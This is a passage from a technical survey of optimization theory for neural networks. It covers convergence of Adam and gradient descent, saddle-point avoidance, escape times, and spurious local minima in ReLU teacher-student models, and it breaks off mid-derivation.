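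Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, removed these restrictions for bounded runs on fully connected networks with analytic activations, proving that every such run of Adam converges to a critical point. The same theorem covers momentum, Nesterov's accelerated gradient, RMSprop, Adamax, Nadam, Nadamax, Adan, AdaBelief, AMSGrad and Yogi. The gradient must come from the full training set, and the step size γₙ must lie between two positive multiples of n^(−ν), where 3/4 < ν ≤ 1. In the version for Adam, the loss is the mean squared error, and the decay rates of the two running averages can be any fixed numbers in [0, 1).

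The proof treats each update as a rescaled gradient step plus a small error. The average m forgets old gradients at a geometric rate, and the parameters have moved only a distance of order γₙ in the recent steps that still matter. So m differs from the current gradient by an amount of order γₙ. The rescaling by 1/(ε + √v) stays between fixed positive bounds, because ε is positive and the gradients of a bounded run are bounded. For some constants c and K, this gives

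L(θₙ) ≤ L(θₙ₋₁) − cγₙ‖∇L(θₙ₋₁)‖² + Kγₙ³

The loss can therefore rise, but its possible rises have a finite sum. The current loss plus a bound on the total of all future rises never increases, and this quantity replaces the loss in the Łojasiewicz argument.

The condition ν > 3/4 comes from bounding the path length. Where the gradient is below about γₙ^τ, for a chosen τ, the steps are at most of order γₙ^(1+τ), and their total length is finite if ν(1 + τ) > 1. Where the gradient is larger, the sum of all future terms γⱼ³ must be at most of order γₙ^(1+2τ), which requires 3ν − 1 ≥ ν(1 + 2τ). Some τ meets both conditions exactly when ν > 3/4. For the loss alone to converge to its value at some critical point, ν > 1/2 is enough. For ν above 1, the step sizes have a finite sum, so the parameters might stop before they reach a critical point.

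The theorem guarantees only slow convergence. It bounds the gap between the loss and its limit by a constant divided by the sum of j^(−ν) over the first n steps. With ν = 0.8 this sum grows like n^0.2, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps. With ν = 1 it grows only like log n. Actual runs may converge much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The result does not cover several features of ordinary training. One is the noise from small batches, which can keep the parameters moving indefinitely when the step size is constant. Earlier work had proved that plain stochastic gradient descent converges to a single point on analytic losses, but with shrinking steps. The eleven methods do not include AdamW, a common variant of Adam that shrinks the weights at each step. The result also excludes ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps.

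The limit may also be a saddle. Absil and Kurdyka (2006) proved in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* that, for analytic losses, a point is stable under gradient flow exactly when it is a local minimum. A point is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close to it. Some trajectories that start near a saddle must therefore move away, but others can still converge to it.

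### When the parameters run to infinity

The theorem for Adam and the argument for gradient flow both assume that the trajectory stays bounded. Patel and Berahas (2024), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, point out that objectives from data science satisfy neither this assumption nor the common alternative, a global limit on how quickly the gradient changes. Even the two-parameter network has no such limit, because its curvature grows with u² + v². Gradient flow on it stays bounded, but gradient descent from u = v = 10 with a step size of 0.1 moves both weights to −89 on the first step and to about 70,000 on the second.

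A smaller step size prevents this kind of overshooting, but it doesn't help if no parameter setting minimizes the loss. In that case, the loss can approach its infimum only if the parameters run to infinity. If the parameters instead returned to some bounded region infinitely often while the loss approached its infimum, they would have an accumulation point. By continuity, the loss at that point would equal the infimum, which contradicts the assumption that no minimizer exists.

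Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, proved that this happens for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer of at least two neurons. Their target function jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of an interval. On the interval from 0 to 1, the best straight line is 3x/2 − 1/4, with a mean squared error of 1/16. Two ReLU neurons can form a ramp of slope k centred on the jump, with an error of 1/(12k). This error approaches zero as k grows but never reaches it, because the network's output is continuous.

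This alone does not rule out gradient flow settling at a critical point with a small positive loss. Gallon and colleagues therefore proved, by induction on the number of neurons, that all critical points have a loss above some positive threshold. The loss never rises along a flow, and a flow that does not diverge must converge to a critical point, so every flow that starts below the threshold diverges to infinity.

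With smooth activations, there may be no best parameter setting even for a smooth target function such as x². Gallon and colleagues found polynomial targets with this property for tanh, the logistic function, softplus and several other activations. In the later theorem of Kranz and colleagues on polynomial targets, two hidden neurons are enough for a quadratic with one input, and 56 for any quadratic with ten inputs. In their experiments, the parameters grew even without the low starting loss that the proof requires. They also grew in networks trained to classify handwritten digits and to solve two differential equations.

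Even with a finite training sample, the loss may approach zero only as the parameters grow without bound. Suppose the network is c + a·σ(wx + b), with σ the logistic function, and the labels at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1. The output is either constant or strictly monotone in x, so it cannot fit all three labels exactly. But with a = 1, c = 0 and b = −w/2, the loss tends to zero as w grows.

Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses*, proved that a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer always has a best parameter setting if the target function has bounded slope, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Of the activations that Gallon and colleagues compared, only ReLU guarantees a best setting for all such targets.

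The existence of a minimum still doesn't guarantee a bounded trajectory. The loss w²e^(−w) has its minimum at w = 0, but gradient flow from any start above 2 increases w without bound. Jentzen and Riekert avoid this difficulty for gradient descent by using many random starts and keeping the lowest loss. Under the bounded-slope condition and further conditions on the target function and the input distribution, they prove that this loss tends to zero as the networks widen, the step size shrinks, and the numbers of steps and starts grow.

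Adding a penalty λ‖θ‖² to a nonnegative loss makes it easy to prove that the parameters stay bounded. Under gradient flow, the penalized loss cannot rise above its starting value P, so ‖θ‖² never exceeds P/λ. With analytic activations and the squared loss, the Łojasiewicz argument then proves convergence without further assumptions. The limit is a critical point of the penalized loss, where the gradient of the original loss equals −2λθ rather than zero.

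### ReLU and other non-smooth losses

A ReLU network's loss has kinks where its gradient does not exist. The Clarke subdifferential at a kink is the set of limits of gradients at nearby smooth points as they approach the kink, together with all weighted averages of these limits. A point is Clarke critical if this set contains zero. For both |x| and −|x|, the set at x = 0 is the interval from −1 to 1, so the minimum of |x| and the maximum of −|x| are both Clarke critical.

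*Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) studies steps along noisy elements of this set. It assumes that the parameters stay bounded, that the noise has mean zero and controlled variance, and that the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. For definable losses, which include those of ReLU networks with the usual loss functions, it proves that with probability one the loss converges and every limit point of the parameters is Clarke critical.

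Their proof treats each step as taking an amount of time equal to the step size. On this time scale, later stretches of the parameters' path come closer and closer to solutions of a generalized gradient flow. For definable losses, this flow strictly lowers the loss from every point that is not Clarke critical. Since the loss converges, no such point can be a limit point of the parameters. If the loss is only assumed to have bounded slope, the method can cycle forever among points that are not critical.

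Unlike the result for Adam, this theorem allows noise, but it does not prove that the parameters converge to one point. The steps become arbitrarily short, but the parameters could keep drifting along a connected set of critical points, such as the trough uv = 1. *GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) overstates the theorem by describing it as convergence to a local optimum.

Kumar's objection to the step sizes is sound. Many training scripts shrink the step size by a constant factor at fixed intervals, so the step sizes have a finite sum. For example, if the step size is divided by ten every 30 epochs and the gradients stay similar in size, the parameters can move no farther in total than they could in about 33 epochs at the initial step size. Kumar also notes that kinks can slow convergence. On convex losses, the standard guarantee requires on the order of a thousand steps to reach an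 error of 0.001 if the loss is smooth, and a million if it is not.

Jentzen and Riekert proved that, for deep ReLU networks, every non-divergent gradient flow trajectory converges to a single point, provided that the target function and the input density are piecewise polynomial. The limit is a critical point under a stricter definition than Clarke's, one that excludes the peak of −|x|.

Even this stricter condition allows points where the loss falls immediately in some direction. For the loss (1 − max(x, 0))², every x < 0 gives a loss of 1 and a gradient of zero, as happens when a ReLU neuron outputs zero on all the data. At x = 0 the slope is 0 on the left and −2 on the right, so moving right immediately lowers the loss. The point still counts as critical in both senses because the gradient is zero at points arbitrarily close to it on the left.

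## Proving that the critical point is not a saddle

The critical point that the parameters converge to may be a saddle. Gradient descent from a random starting point converges to a strict saddle with probability zero, under conditions that mathematicians have loosened considerably since 2016. Non-strict saddles are harder to exclude, and some attract a large share of starting points.

### The stable manifold argument

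Each step of gradient descent moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), and training repeats this step. Near a critical point, a step multiplies the offset from that point along each eigenvector of the Hessian by about 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If η is small, the offset shrinks where λ is positive and grows where λ is negative. On a quadratic loss, a run can therefore converge to a strict saddle only if its starting offset is exactly zero in every direction of negative curvature. These starting points form a flat subspace of lower dimension, which a random start misses with probability one.

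Lee and colleagues extend this to general losses in two steps. The first uses the centre-stable manifold theorem, a classical result about applying a map repeatedly. Around each strict saddle there is a neighbourhood B and a surface W through the saddle, and any run that stays in B forever must lie on W. The surface may be curved, but it has zero volume because it has at least one dimension fewer than the parameter space.

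The second step deals with starts outside B. A run that converges to the saddle enters B at some step T and stays there, and from then on it lies on W. Its start is therefore in the set of points that land on W after T steps. This set has zero volume for every T if, for any set of zero volume, the points that one step sends into it also form a set of zero volume. The union of these sets over T = 0, 1, 2, … then has zero volume too, because there are only countably many of them.

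Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with the loss x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4, which has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and replaces y with 1.1y − 0.1y³. W is the line y = 0, the only line Lee and colleagues mention. Pulling W back one step adds the lines y = ±√11 (about ±3.32), because a single step carries them onto W. The next pull-back adds y ≈ ±4.32, and further lines approach y ≈ ±4.58, beyond which runs diverge. Together, these infinitely many lines have zero area.

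### Loosening the assumptions

The second step of the proof fails if g can map a whole region to a saddle. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, give a one-parameter example. The loss is θ² when |θ| > 2 and θ⁴/2 − 3θ² + 8 otherwise, so it has a local maximum at zero. With η = 0.5, gradient descent started anywhere with |θ| > 2 reaches that maximum in one step and stays there. With η = 0.25, a step from the same region only halves θ.

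A map is non-singular if, for every set of zero volume, the points it sends into that set also have zero volume. Lee and colleagues guarantee that g is non-singular by assuming that the curvature is at most some M everywhere and η is below 1/M. Every factor 1 − ηλ is then positive, so g is invertible and its inverse is smooth.

Their original proof also treated saddles one at a time, so it applied only when there were at most countably many. But symmetric losses often have curves of saddles. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed this restriction. The neighbourhoods B cover all the strict saddles, and by a standard fact of topology, countably many of these neighbourhoods are enough to cover them. Panageas and Piliouras also replaced the global bound on curvature with a bound inside a convex open region that gradient descent never leaves.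 In the example above, the strip |y| < 1.5 is such a region for η = 0.1, although the curvature is unbounded over the whole plane.

Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, dropped the curvature bound. They prove that if the loss has continuous second derivatives, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant step size, however large. At any given θ with Hessian H, the determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so only finitely many step sizes can make it zero. Therefore, for almost every η, the determinant is zero only on a set of parameters with zero volume, which is enough to make g non-singular.

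The same reasoning applies to any critical point that repels nearby runs. If the sharpness at a local minimum is above 2/η, where η is the step size, each step near the minimum multiplies the offset in the sharpest direction by a factor below −1. For almost every starting point, gradient descent with that step size therefore does not converge to that minimum.

Musat and Boumal's main result concerns line search, where the optimizer tries a large step size and shrinks it by a fixed factor until the loss falls by enough. The accepted step size can jump when the parameters change slightly, so the update is no longer one smooth map. They modify the standard method so that, when the gradient is small, the search begins from the last accepted step size instead of the large one. If the run converges, the step size eventually stays constant, and the manifold theorem applies from then on. Each earlier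 step applies one of countably many maps, and for almost every initial step size all of these maps are non-singular. The proof does not cover the unmodified method. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) covers step sizes that follow a schedule fixed in advance, provided their sum diverges and they meet a further technical condition.

ReLU networks need a separate proof because their loss has kinks. Earlier work assumed that their update map is non-singular. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that it is non-singular for almost every step size when the network consists of fully connected, convolutional or softmax attention layers with piecewise analytic activations. The data can be arbitrary, but the function ℓ that compares outputs with labels must be analytic. The result also holds for each step on a small batch.

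The main difficulty is that the earlier layers could map a whole region of parameters onto a later layer's kinks, even though those kinks occupy zero volume among that layer's inputs. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar show, layer by layer, that this happens only where the loss stays analytic anyway, for instance where the previous layer outputs exactly zero throughout the region. The loss is therefore analytic outside a set of zero volume, and there the determinant of I − ηH can again vanish only on a set of zero volume.

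They expect residual connections, which standard transformers use, to need only routine changes to the proof. Their method does not extend to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights several times.

Non-singularity establishes only the second step of the stable manifold argument. The first step still requires the update map to be smooth near the saddle, but in a ReLU network a saddle can lie on a kink, as the point where all parameters are zero always does. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) avoids this problem for one small network by showing that the trajectories in question eventually stay where the loss is smooth.

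### Why a limit must still exist

Like Lee and colleagues' original result, these later theorems rule out strict saddles as limits but don't prove that a limit exists. Musat and Boumal's theorem holds even for step sizes so large that most runs diverge. They also point out that a run could repeatedly return close to a saddle without converging to it, and this would still satisfy their definition of avoidance.

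A proof that gradient descent reaches a local minimum must also show that every saddle is strict and that the parameters converge. The Łojasiewicz argument, for example, proves convergence for bounded runs on analytic losses. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* extends the stable manifold argument to block coordinate descent, mirror descent and proximal methods, but not to Adam.

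The random start must also have a probability density. Shamir (2018) notes in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* that orthogonal initialization, a common scheme for weight matrices, sets each weight to 1 or −1 when every layer has only one weight. For the two-parameter network, half of these starts have u = −v, and gradient flow takes them all to the saddle.

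### Saddles that second derivatives do not reveal

If a saddle is not strict, training from a random start can converge to it with positive probability. Suppose a linear network uses the same weight u three times in a row, with loss (u³ − 1)²/2. Gradient flow follows du/dt = 3u²(1 − u³). From any negative start, u rises towards 0 but never passes it, even though the loss is lower just past 0. If the initial weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all runs converge to this saddle, where the loss is 1/2. Non-singularity does not prevent this, because the runs approach the saddle without any region of starts collapsing onto it in a finite number of steps.

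The three-weight loss (uvw − 1)²/2 also has a non-strict saddle at the origin, but gradient flow converges to it from almost no starting point. The flow conserves u² − v² and v² − w², which are both zero at the origin, so it can reach the origin only from points with |u| = |v| = |w|, which form four lines. Most losses have no such conserved quantities, so ruling out convergence to their non-strict saddles requires another argument, because the second derivative at such a saddle is not negative in any direction.

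Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026), in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, developed one for gradient flow. Let k be the lowest order at which the loss varies near the saddle, which is 2 for a strict saddle and 3 for the origin here. Write the offset from the saddle as a distance r times a unit vector s. To leading order, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by rᵏp(s), where p is a function on the unit sphere. Gradient flow becomes approximately

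dr/dt = −k r^(k−1) p(s),  ds/dt = −r^(k−2) ∇p(s)

For k = 3, the direction s turns more and more slowly as r shrinks. Achour and colleagues remove this slowdown by dividing both equations by r^(k−2), which changes the speed of the flow but not its path:

dr/dτ = −k r p(s),  ds/dτ = −∇p(s)

In the new time τ, the direction follows gradient flow on p, however small r is. Where p is negative, r grows and the trajectory escapes. A trajectory can converge to the saddle only if its direction approaches critical points of p where p is positive or zero. If p curves downward in some direction at each of these points, the stable manifold argument, applied in the new coordinates, shows that almost every trajectory avoids them.

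The three-weight network satisfies the condition. Its p(s) = −s₁s₂s₃ has 14 critical points on the sphere. Four are maxima, where the three components have equal size and a negative product. Six lie on the coordinate axes and are strict saddles with p = 0. The other four are minima with p negative. These are the directions in which the loss falls fastest.

Achour and colleagues call a saddle that meets this condition weakly strict, and tamed if the critical points of p are also isolated. They prove that gradient flow on a smooth loss converges to tamed weakly strict saddles only from a set of starting points with zero volume. For analytic losses, they also rule out repeated close approaches if the saddles form a connected, closed and bounded set. The further saddles of the three-weight loss, which lie along the coordinate axes, are all tamed and weakly strict. Gradient flow on this loss is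 bounded and must converge, so it converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point.

For wider linear networks, the result is less complete. Achour and colleagues prove that a saddle is weakly strict if exactly k layers have all weights zero. The all-zero setting meets this condition whenever the inputs and labels are correlated. But such saddles are usually not tamed. Rotating the hidden neurons in one layer and undoing the rotation in the next leaves p unchanged, so the critical points of p form continuous families.

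Achour and colleagues conjecture that their theorems hold even when the critical points of p are not isolated. Applying their method more widely to linear networks depends on this conjecture. When all layers are zero, the conserved differences between layers already show that training converges to that point from almost no starting point. The conjecture would matter most where only some layers are zero and those differences do not determine whether training can converge there. The result on linear networks also does not cover saddles at which no layer is zero.

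### How long an escape takes

Near a strict saddle with curvature −λ, an offset δ in the downhill direction grows like δe^(λt) under gradient flow. It reaches size 1 after

t = ln(1/δ)/λ

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.005, this gives about 2,760 units of time. Halving δ adds only about 139 units, so a very small offset adds much less time than a very small curvature.

The starting offset affects escape time far more at a non-strict saddle than at a strict one. If every weight starts at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the three-weight network's escape time drops from about 1,000 units to about 100, while the two-weight network's drops only from about 7 to about 4.6. For k ≥ 3 weights that all start at δ, the escape time is about δ^(−(k−2))/(k − 2), which is about 333,000 for k = 5 and δ = 0.01.

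*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses this difference to explain how a learning problem can be computationally hard even when its loss has no bad local minima. Strict saddles are unlikely to cause the hardness if their negative curvature is bounded away from zero. Non-strict saddles can cause it because the loss may fall only when several weights change together in the right way. The paper's example is parity, where the target function depends on whether the number of active inputs is even or odd.

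Even strict saddles can cause long delays when training passes several of them, as Du and colleagues show with the loss they constructed. Near the first saddle the loss is −γx² + by², so while x grows at rate 2γ, y shrinks at rate 2b. The run must leave the second saddle along y, and a slow first escape makes its offset in that direction much smaller. Recovering that offset takes b/γ times as long as the first escape, so the total time grows by a factor of at least (b + γ)/γ.

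Their proof uses b = e and γ = 1, which makes the factor about 3.7. The resulting lower bound is about 136,000 steps in 10 dimensions and about 70 billion in 20. In their simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, each plateau lasted longer than the one before, as predicted. The minima in this construction lie outside the region where training starts, and Du and colleagues left open whether the same delay can occur when the minima lie inside it. Slow escape can occur even with two parameters, as in the example Zuo (2020) constructed in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*.

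Added noise prevents the offsets from becoming so small. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) studies gradient descent that adds a small random displacement when the gradient is small and no displacement has been added recently. The points from which gradient descent would remain stuck near a strict saddle form a thin band, and a random displacement is unlikely to land in it. In Du and colleagues' simulations, this method spent about the same time at every saddle.

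Jin and colleagues prove that the method finds a point where the gradient is at most ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how quickly the Hessian changes. Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, the same as finding a small gradient alone. The number of steps grows with the number of parameters d only by a factor of about log⁴d. For stochastic gradients that change smoothly, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) proves a bound of order 1/ε⁴.

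These guarantees do not fully exclude saddles. With ρ = 1, a saddle with curvature −0.005 meets the criterion unless ε is below 0.000025, which makes 1/ε² more than a billion. A non-strict saddle meets it for every ε, because its gradient is zero and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

The noise from small batches may also fail to help. Lee and colleagues note that such proofs require noise with variance in every direction, which batch noise often lacks. In the two-parameter network, the loss on a single example is x²(uv − 1)²/2. Its gradient at the saddle is zero for every x, so batch noise vanishes at the point where training would need it to escape. On the line u = −v, every batch gradient points along the line, so a run that starts there never leaves it.

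Depth alone can make plain gradient descent slow. Shamir studied losses of the form f(w₁w₂⋯wₖ), where each layer is a single weight. One example is the squared loss with target −1, whose local minima are all global. Even so, Shamir proved that the number of steps gradient descent needs grows at least exponentially with the depth k under standard random initializations, and gave a nearly matching upper bound.

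For weights with mean zero and variance one, the delay comes from tiny gradients. The derivative with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others. If the weights are Gaussian, their average absolute value is about 0.8, so with 50 layers the product of the other 49 averages about 0.000016 in absolute value. The proof also shows that the gradient stays tiny throughout a region around the starting point, and that training takes exponentially many steps to leave it.

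Starting all the weights near 1 does not avoid the problem when the target is −1. The weights first decrease together, and once they are somewhat below 1, their product is almost zero. Progress stays slow until one weight becomes negative. The others then grow, and training converges.

Shamir also trained products of two to eight matrices of size 25 × 25 towards minus the identity matrix. With the usual random initialization, the number of steps again appeared to grow exponentially with depth. Wider layers, added noise, adaptive step sizes or a different initialization might avoid the delay, so the result does not show that every deep linear network is this hard to train.

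### Checking a critical point is hard

Even with exact derivatives, it can be difficult to determine whether a critical point is a local minimum. Consider the polynomial

Q(x) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ xᵢ²xⱼ²

Suppose the loss is a polynomial Q whose terms all have degree four. Q, its gradient and its Hessian are all zero at the origin. If Q is negative at some point v, it is also negative at cv for every nonzero c, so it is negative at points arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when Q is never negative. This is easy to check for two variables. For example, x⁴ − 6x²y² + y⁴ is negative at x = y = 1, so the origin is not a local minimum. For many variables and arbitrary coefficients, deciding whether the origin is a local minimum is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every Q unless P = NP.

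*Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) strengthens an earlier proof of this result by showing that the problem remains hard for polynomials of degree four even when the coefficients are small integers. A polynomial-time test exists for degree three. According to *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (2016), efficient algorithms can find points that pass a third-order test for a local minimum, but finding one that passes the fourth-order test is also NP-hard, even for well-behaved functions.

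These results concern the worst case over all polynomials, and the loss of a particular network may be easier to analyse. A critical point is also easy to identify as a local minimum when the loss there is zero, because a nonnegative loss cannot fall further, or when every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is positive.

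## Bad local minima, and how width avoids them

Even when training converges to a local minimum, the loss there may be well above the lowest value the network can reach. Linear networks have no such spurious minima under mild conditions, but ReLU networks can have many.

### Linear networks

In 1989, Baldi and Hornik proved that linear networks with one hidden layer have no spurious minima under the squared loss, and conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. Kawaguchi (2016) proved the conjecture for every depth and all layer widths in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. The proof assumes that there are no more outputs than inputs, that the data matrices have full rank, and that a certain matrix computed from the data has distinct eigenvalues. Under these assumptions, every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle.

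This holds because the loss is a convex function of the product P of all the layers. Take two layers, P = W₂W₁, and suppose W₁ is square and invertible. A small change in W₂ can then produce any small change Δ in the product, because (W₂ + ΔW₁⁻¹)W₁ = P + Δ. So at a local minimum, no small change in P lowers the loss, and by convexity no large change does either. Layers that are not invertible need a longer argument. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent, 2017) extended the result to every convex differentiable loss, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input layer or the output layer. If the convex loss is not differentiable, linear networks can have local minima that are not global.

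Kawaguchi also states a version for deep ReLU networks, but it assumes that each path through the network is on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over these random states makes the network linear. In an actual ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which neurons are active, so the result does not apply.

### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

In a teacher-student model, one network (the teacher) supplies the labels and another (the student) learns to reproduce them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a simple case in which both networks have the form

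G(x) = Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x)

The teacher has k neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. A student with k neurons can reach zero population loss by copying the teacher, but Safran and Shamir proved that spurious minima exist for every k from 6 to 20.

Their proof relies on a computer. Gradient descent first supplies a candidate point where the gradient has a tiny norm ε and the smallest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian is positive. If B bounds the third derivatives nearby, then moving a distance t from the candidate changes the loss by at least

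λt²/2 − εt − Bt³/6

When ε is small enough, this is positive at some small radius r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the ball inside contains a local minimum. Safran and Shamir bounded ε, λ and B with software that guarantees its numerical precision. For k = 6, they located a minimum to within about 10⁻⁷, with a loss of about 0.025, compared with about 3.9 for a network that always outputs zero.

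At this minimum, five of the student's six neurons nearly match one teacher neuron each. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron v, at an angle of about 140°, with a component of −0.60 along v. The identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 helps explain why such a reversed neuron can be stable. Reversing a neuron changes the sign of z but not |z|, so only the linear part is badly wrong. The other five neurons compensate by each having a component of 0.31 along v. The six components add up to about 0.94, close to the teacher's total of 1, and a small turn of the reversed neuron would raise the loss.

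Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts at each width. The share that ended at a verified spurious minimum was 0.3% at width 6, 34.6% at width 10, 80.3% at width 15 and 94% at width 20. Teachers don't have to be exactly perpendicular to produce spurious minima. Random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, and Safran and Shamir proved that almost all teachers of these sizes with such weights also produce them.

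The number of minima of a given type is a poor guide to how often training reaches them. According to a formula in *Symmetry & Critical Points for a Model Shallow Neural Network* (Arjevani and Field, 2021), the minimum described above has 4,320 equivalent copies at width 6, while the global minimum has 720, one for each ordering of the neurons. Yet only three of the 1,000 runs ended at one of the 4,320. Arjevani and Field also proved that the loss at this type of minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k as the networks grow, but at some other types approaches a positive constant.

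Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sort the minima into families by the number of reversed neurons. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the dot products of the student's neurons with one another and with the teacher's, so equations for these dot products are enough to follow training. To solve the equations at a minimum, Huang et al. assume that all reversed neurons share one pattern of dot products and all other neurons share another. The losses they calculate match those at which simulated runs stop, but their list of families may be incomplete because of the symmetry assumption.

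They simulated gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 neurons:

| Reversed neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

### What a few extra neurons change

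In these simulations, one extra neuron eliminates the minima that have a single reversed neuron, and with two extra neurons nearly every run succeeds. But in a separate comparison of optimizers by Huang and colleagues, gradient descent with 19 neurons succeeded in only 77.50% of runs, so the gain from the second neuron is uncertain. Safran and Shamir had earlier seen a similar trend. With a teacher of 19 neurons, one extra student neuron reduced the share of trapped runs from 93.4% to 49.1%. With two extra neurons, they found no spurious minima at any student width up to 20.

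Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, offer an explanation based on splitting neurons. Splitting one neuron w of a spurious minimum into two copies of w/2 leaves the output unchanged, but the copies can then move apart, to w/2 + u and w/2 − u. Together they output slightly more than the original neuron near its boundary w · x = 0, and the same elsewhere. If the student's output is too low on average along that boundary, with each input weighted by (u · x)², the loss falls. For perpendicular teachers, Safran and colleagues prove that splitting a neuron turns the minimum into a saddle from which the loss can decrease, provided the sizes of the weights meet a certain condition. They checked that condition numerically.

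The theorem covers only points that arise from splitting. A wider network can also have spurious minima that do not arise this way. According to Huang and colleagues, these include the surviving minima with two or more reversed neurons.

For other teachers, even splitting may not help. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with three neurons in two dimensions, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, and proved that the student has a spurious minimum at every width of three or more. The output is too high along the boundary of one of the student's neurons, so moving copies of that neuron apart would raise the loss. Splitting it any number of times therefore leaves a local minimum. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

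Zimmermann and colleagues remove this minimum by adding a linear skip connection, a trainable term b · x that goes straight from the input to the output. Because max(0, −z) + z = max(0, z), a reversed neuron and a suitable skip term together compute the same function as a correctly oriented neuron. They prove that no spurious minimum with non-negative output weights remains if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and its weight vectors lie in a plane. They conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary, but their proof does not yet cover the perpendicular teachers of Safran and Shamir.

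### Neurons that never activate

The networks above have no biases, and Gaussian inputs fall on both sides of every neuron's boundary. With biases and a bounded range of inputs, a ReLU neuron can output zero on every input. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) uses such inactive neurons to construct local minima and to prove that training does not reach a global minimum.

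Any local minimum of a small ReLU network can be turned into a local minimum of any larger one by adding neurons with zero input weights, negative biases and zero output weights. The added neurons still output zero after any sufficiently small change to the parameters, so they can't help lower the loss.

Jentzen and Riekert apply this to the best parameter setting at each smaller width. Adding a neuron always lowers the best achievable loss unless that loss is already zero, so these settings give local minima at many different loss levels. If the target function is x² on the interval from 0 to 1 and the inputs are uniformly distributed, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons has local minima at at least 1,001 loss levels. The highest of these is about 0.089, where the network's output is constant.

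The proof about training has three steps. First, a neuron that is inactive at the start has zero gradient, and Adam's running averages of that gradient also stay at zero, so neither stochastic gradient descent nor Adam ever changes its weights. Second, a network with an inactive neuron can do no better than a network with one fewer neuron, whose best loss is strictly higher than the full network's. Third, if each neuron independently starts inactive with probability p, all h neurons start active with probability (1 − p)ʰ, which tends to zero as h grows.

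With one input between 0 and 1 and independent Gaussian starting weights and biases of equal variance, p is 3/8. The chance that all neurons start active is about 0.9% for ten neurons and less than 0.01% for twenty. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with mean squared error on continuous target functions that they cannot represent exactly. It also applies to training with momentum, AdaGrad or RMSprop.

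Missing the global minimum in this way may increase the loss very little. A network with N active neurons can approximate x² on this interval with N straight pieces, giving a loss of about 1/(180N⁴). If 375 of 1,000 neurons never activate, the best achievable loss is about 6.5 times as large, but still below 10⁻¹³. Jentzen and Riekert stress that training may still find local minima that are almost as good as the global one.

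### How very wide networks avoid the question

For a very wide network, one can sometimes prove that the training loss tends to zero without classifying any critical points. Suppose that for some μ > 0 the inequality

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL

holds along the whole path of gradient flow. Since dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², it follows that dL/dt ≤ −2μL, and therefore

L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2μt)

The path cannot end at a saddle or a spurious minimum, because the loss is zero at any critical point where the inequality holds. The inequality is a Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent 1/2 and a limiting loss of zero, so the path-length argument shows that the parameters travel a total distance of at most √(2L(0)/μ) and therefore converge to a single point.

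To see when the inequality holds, collect the network's errors on the n training examples in a vector r, scaled so that L = ‖r‖²/2. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with the same scaling. Then ∇L = Jᵀr, so

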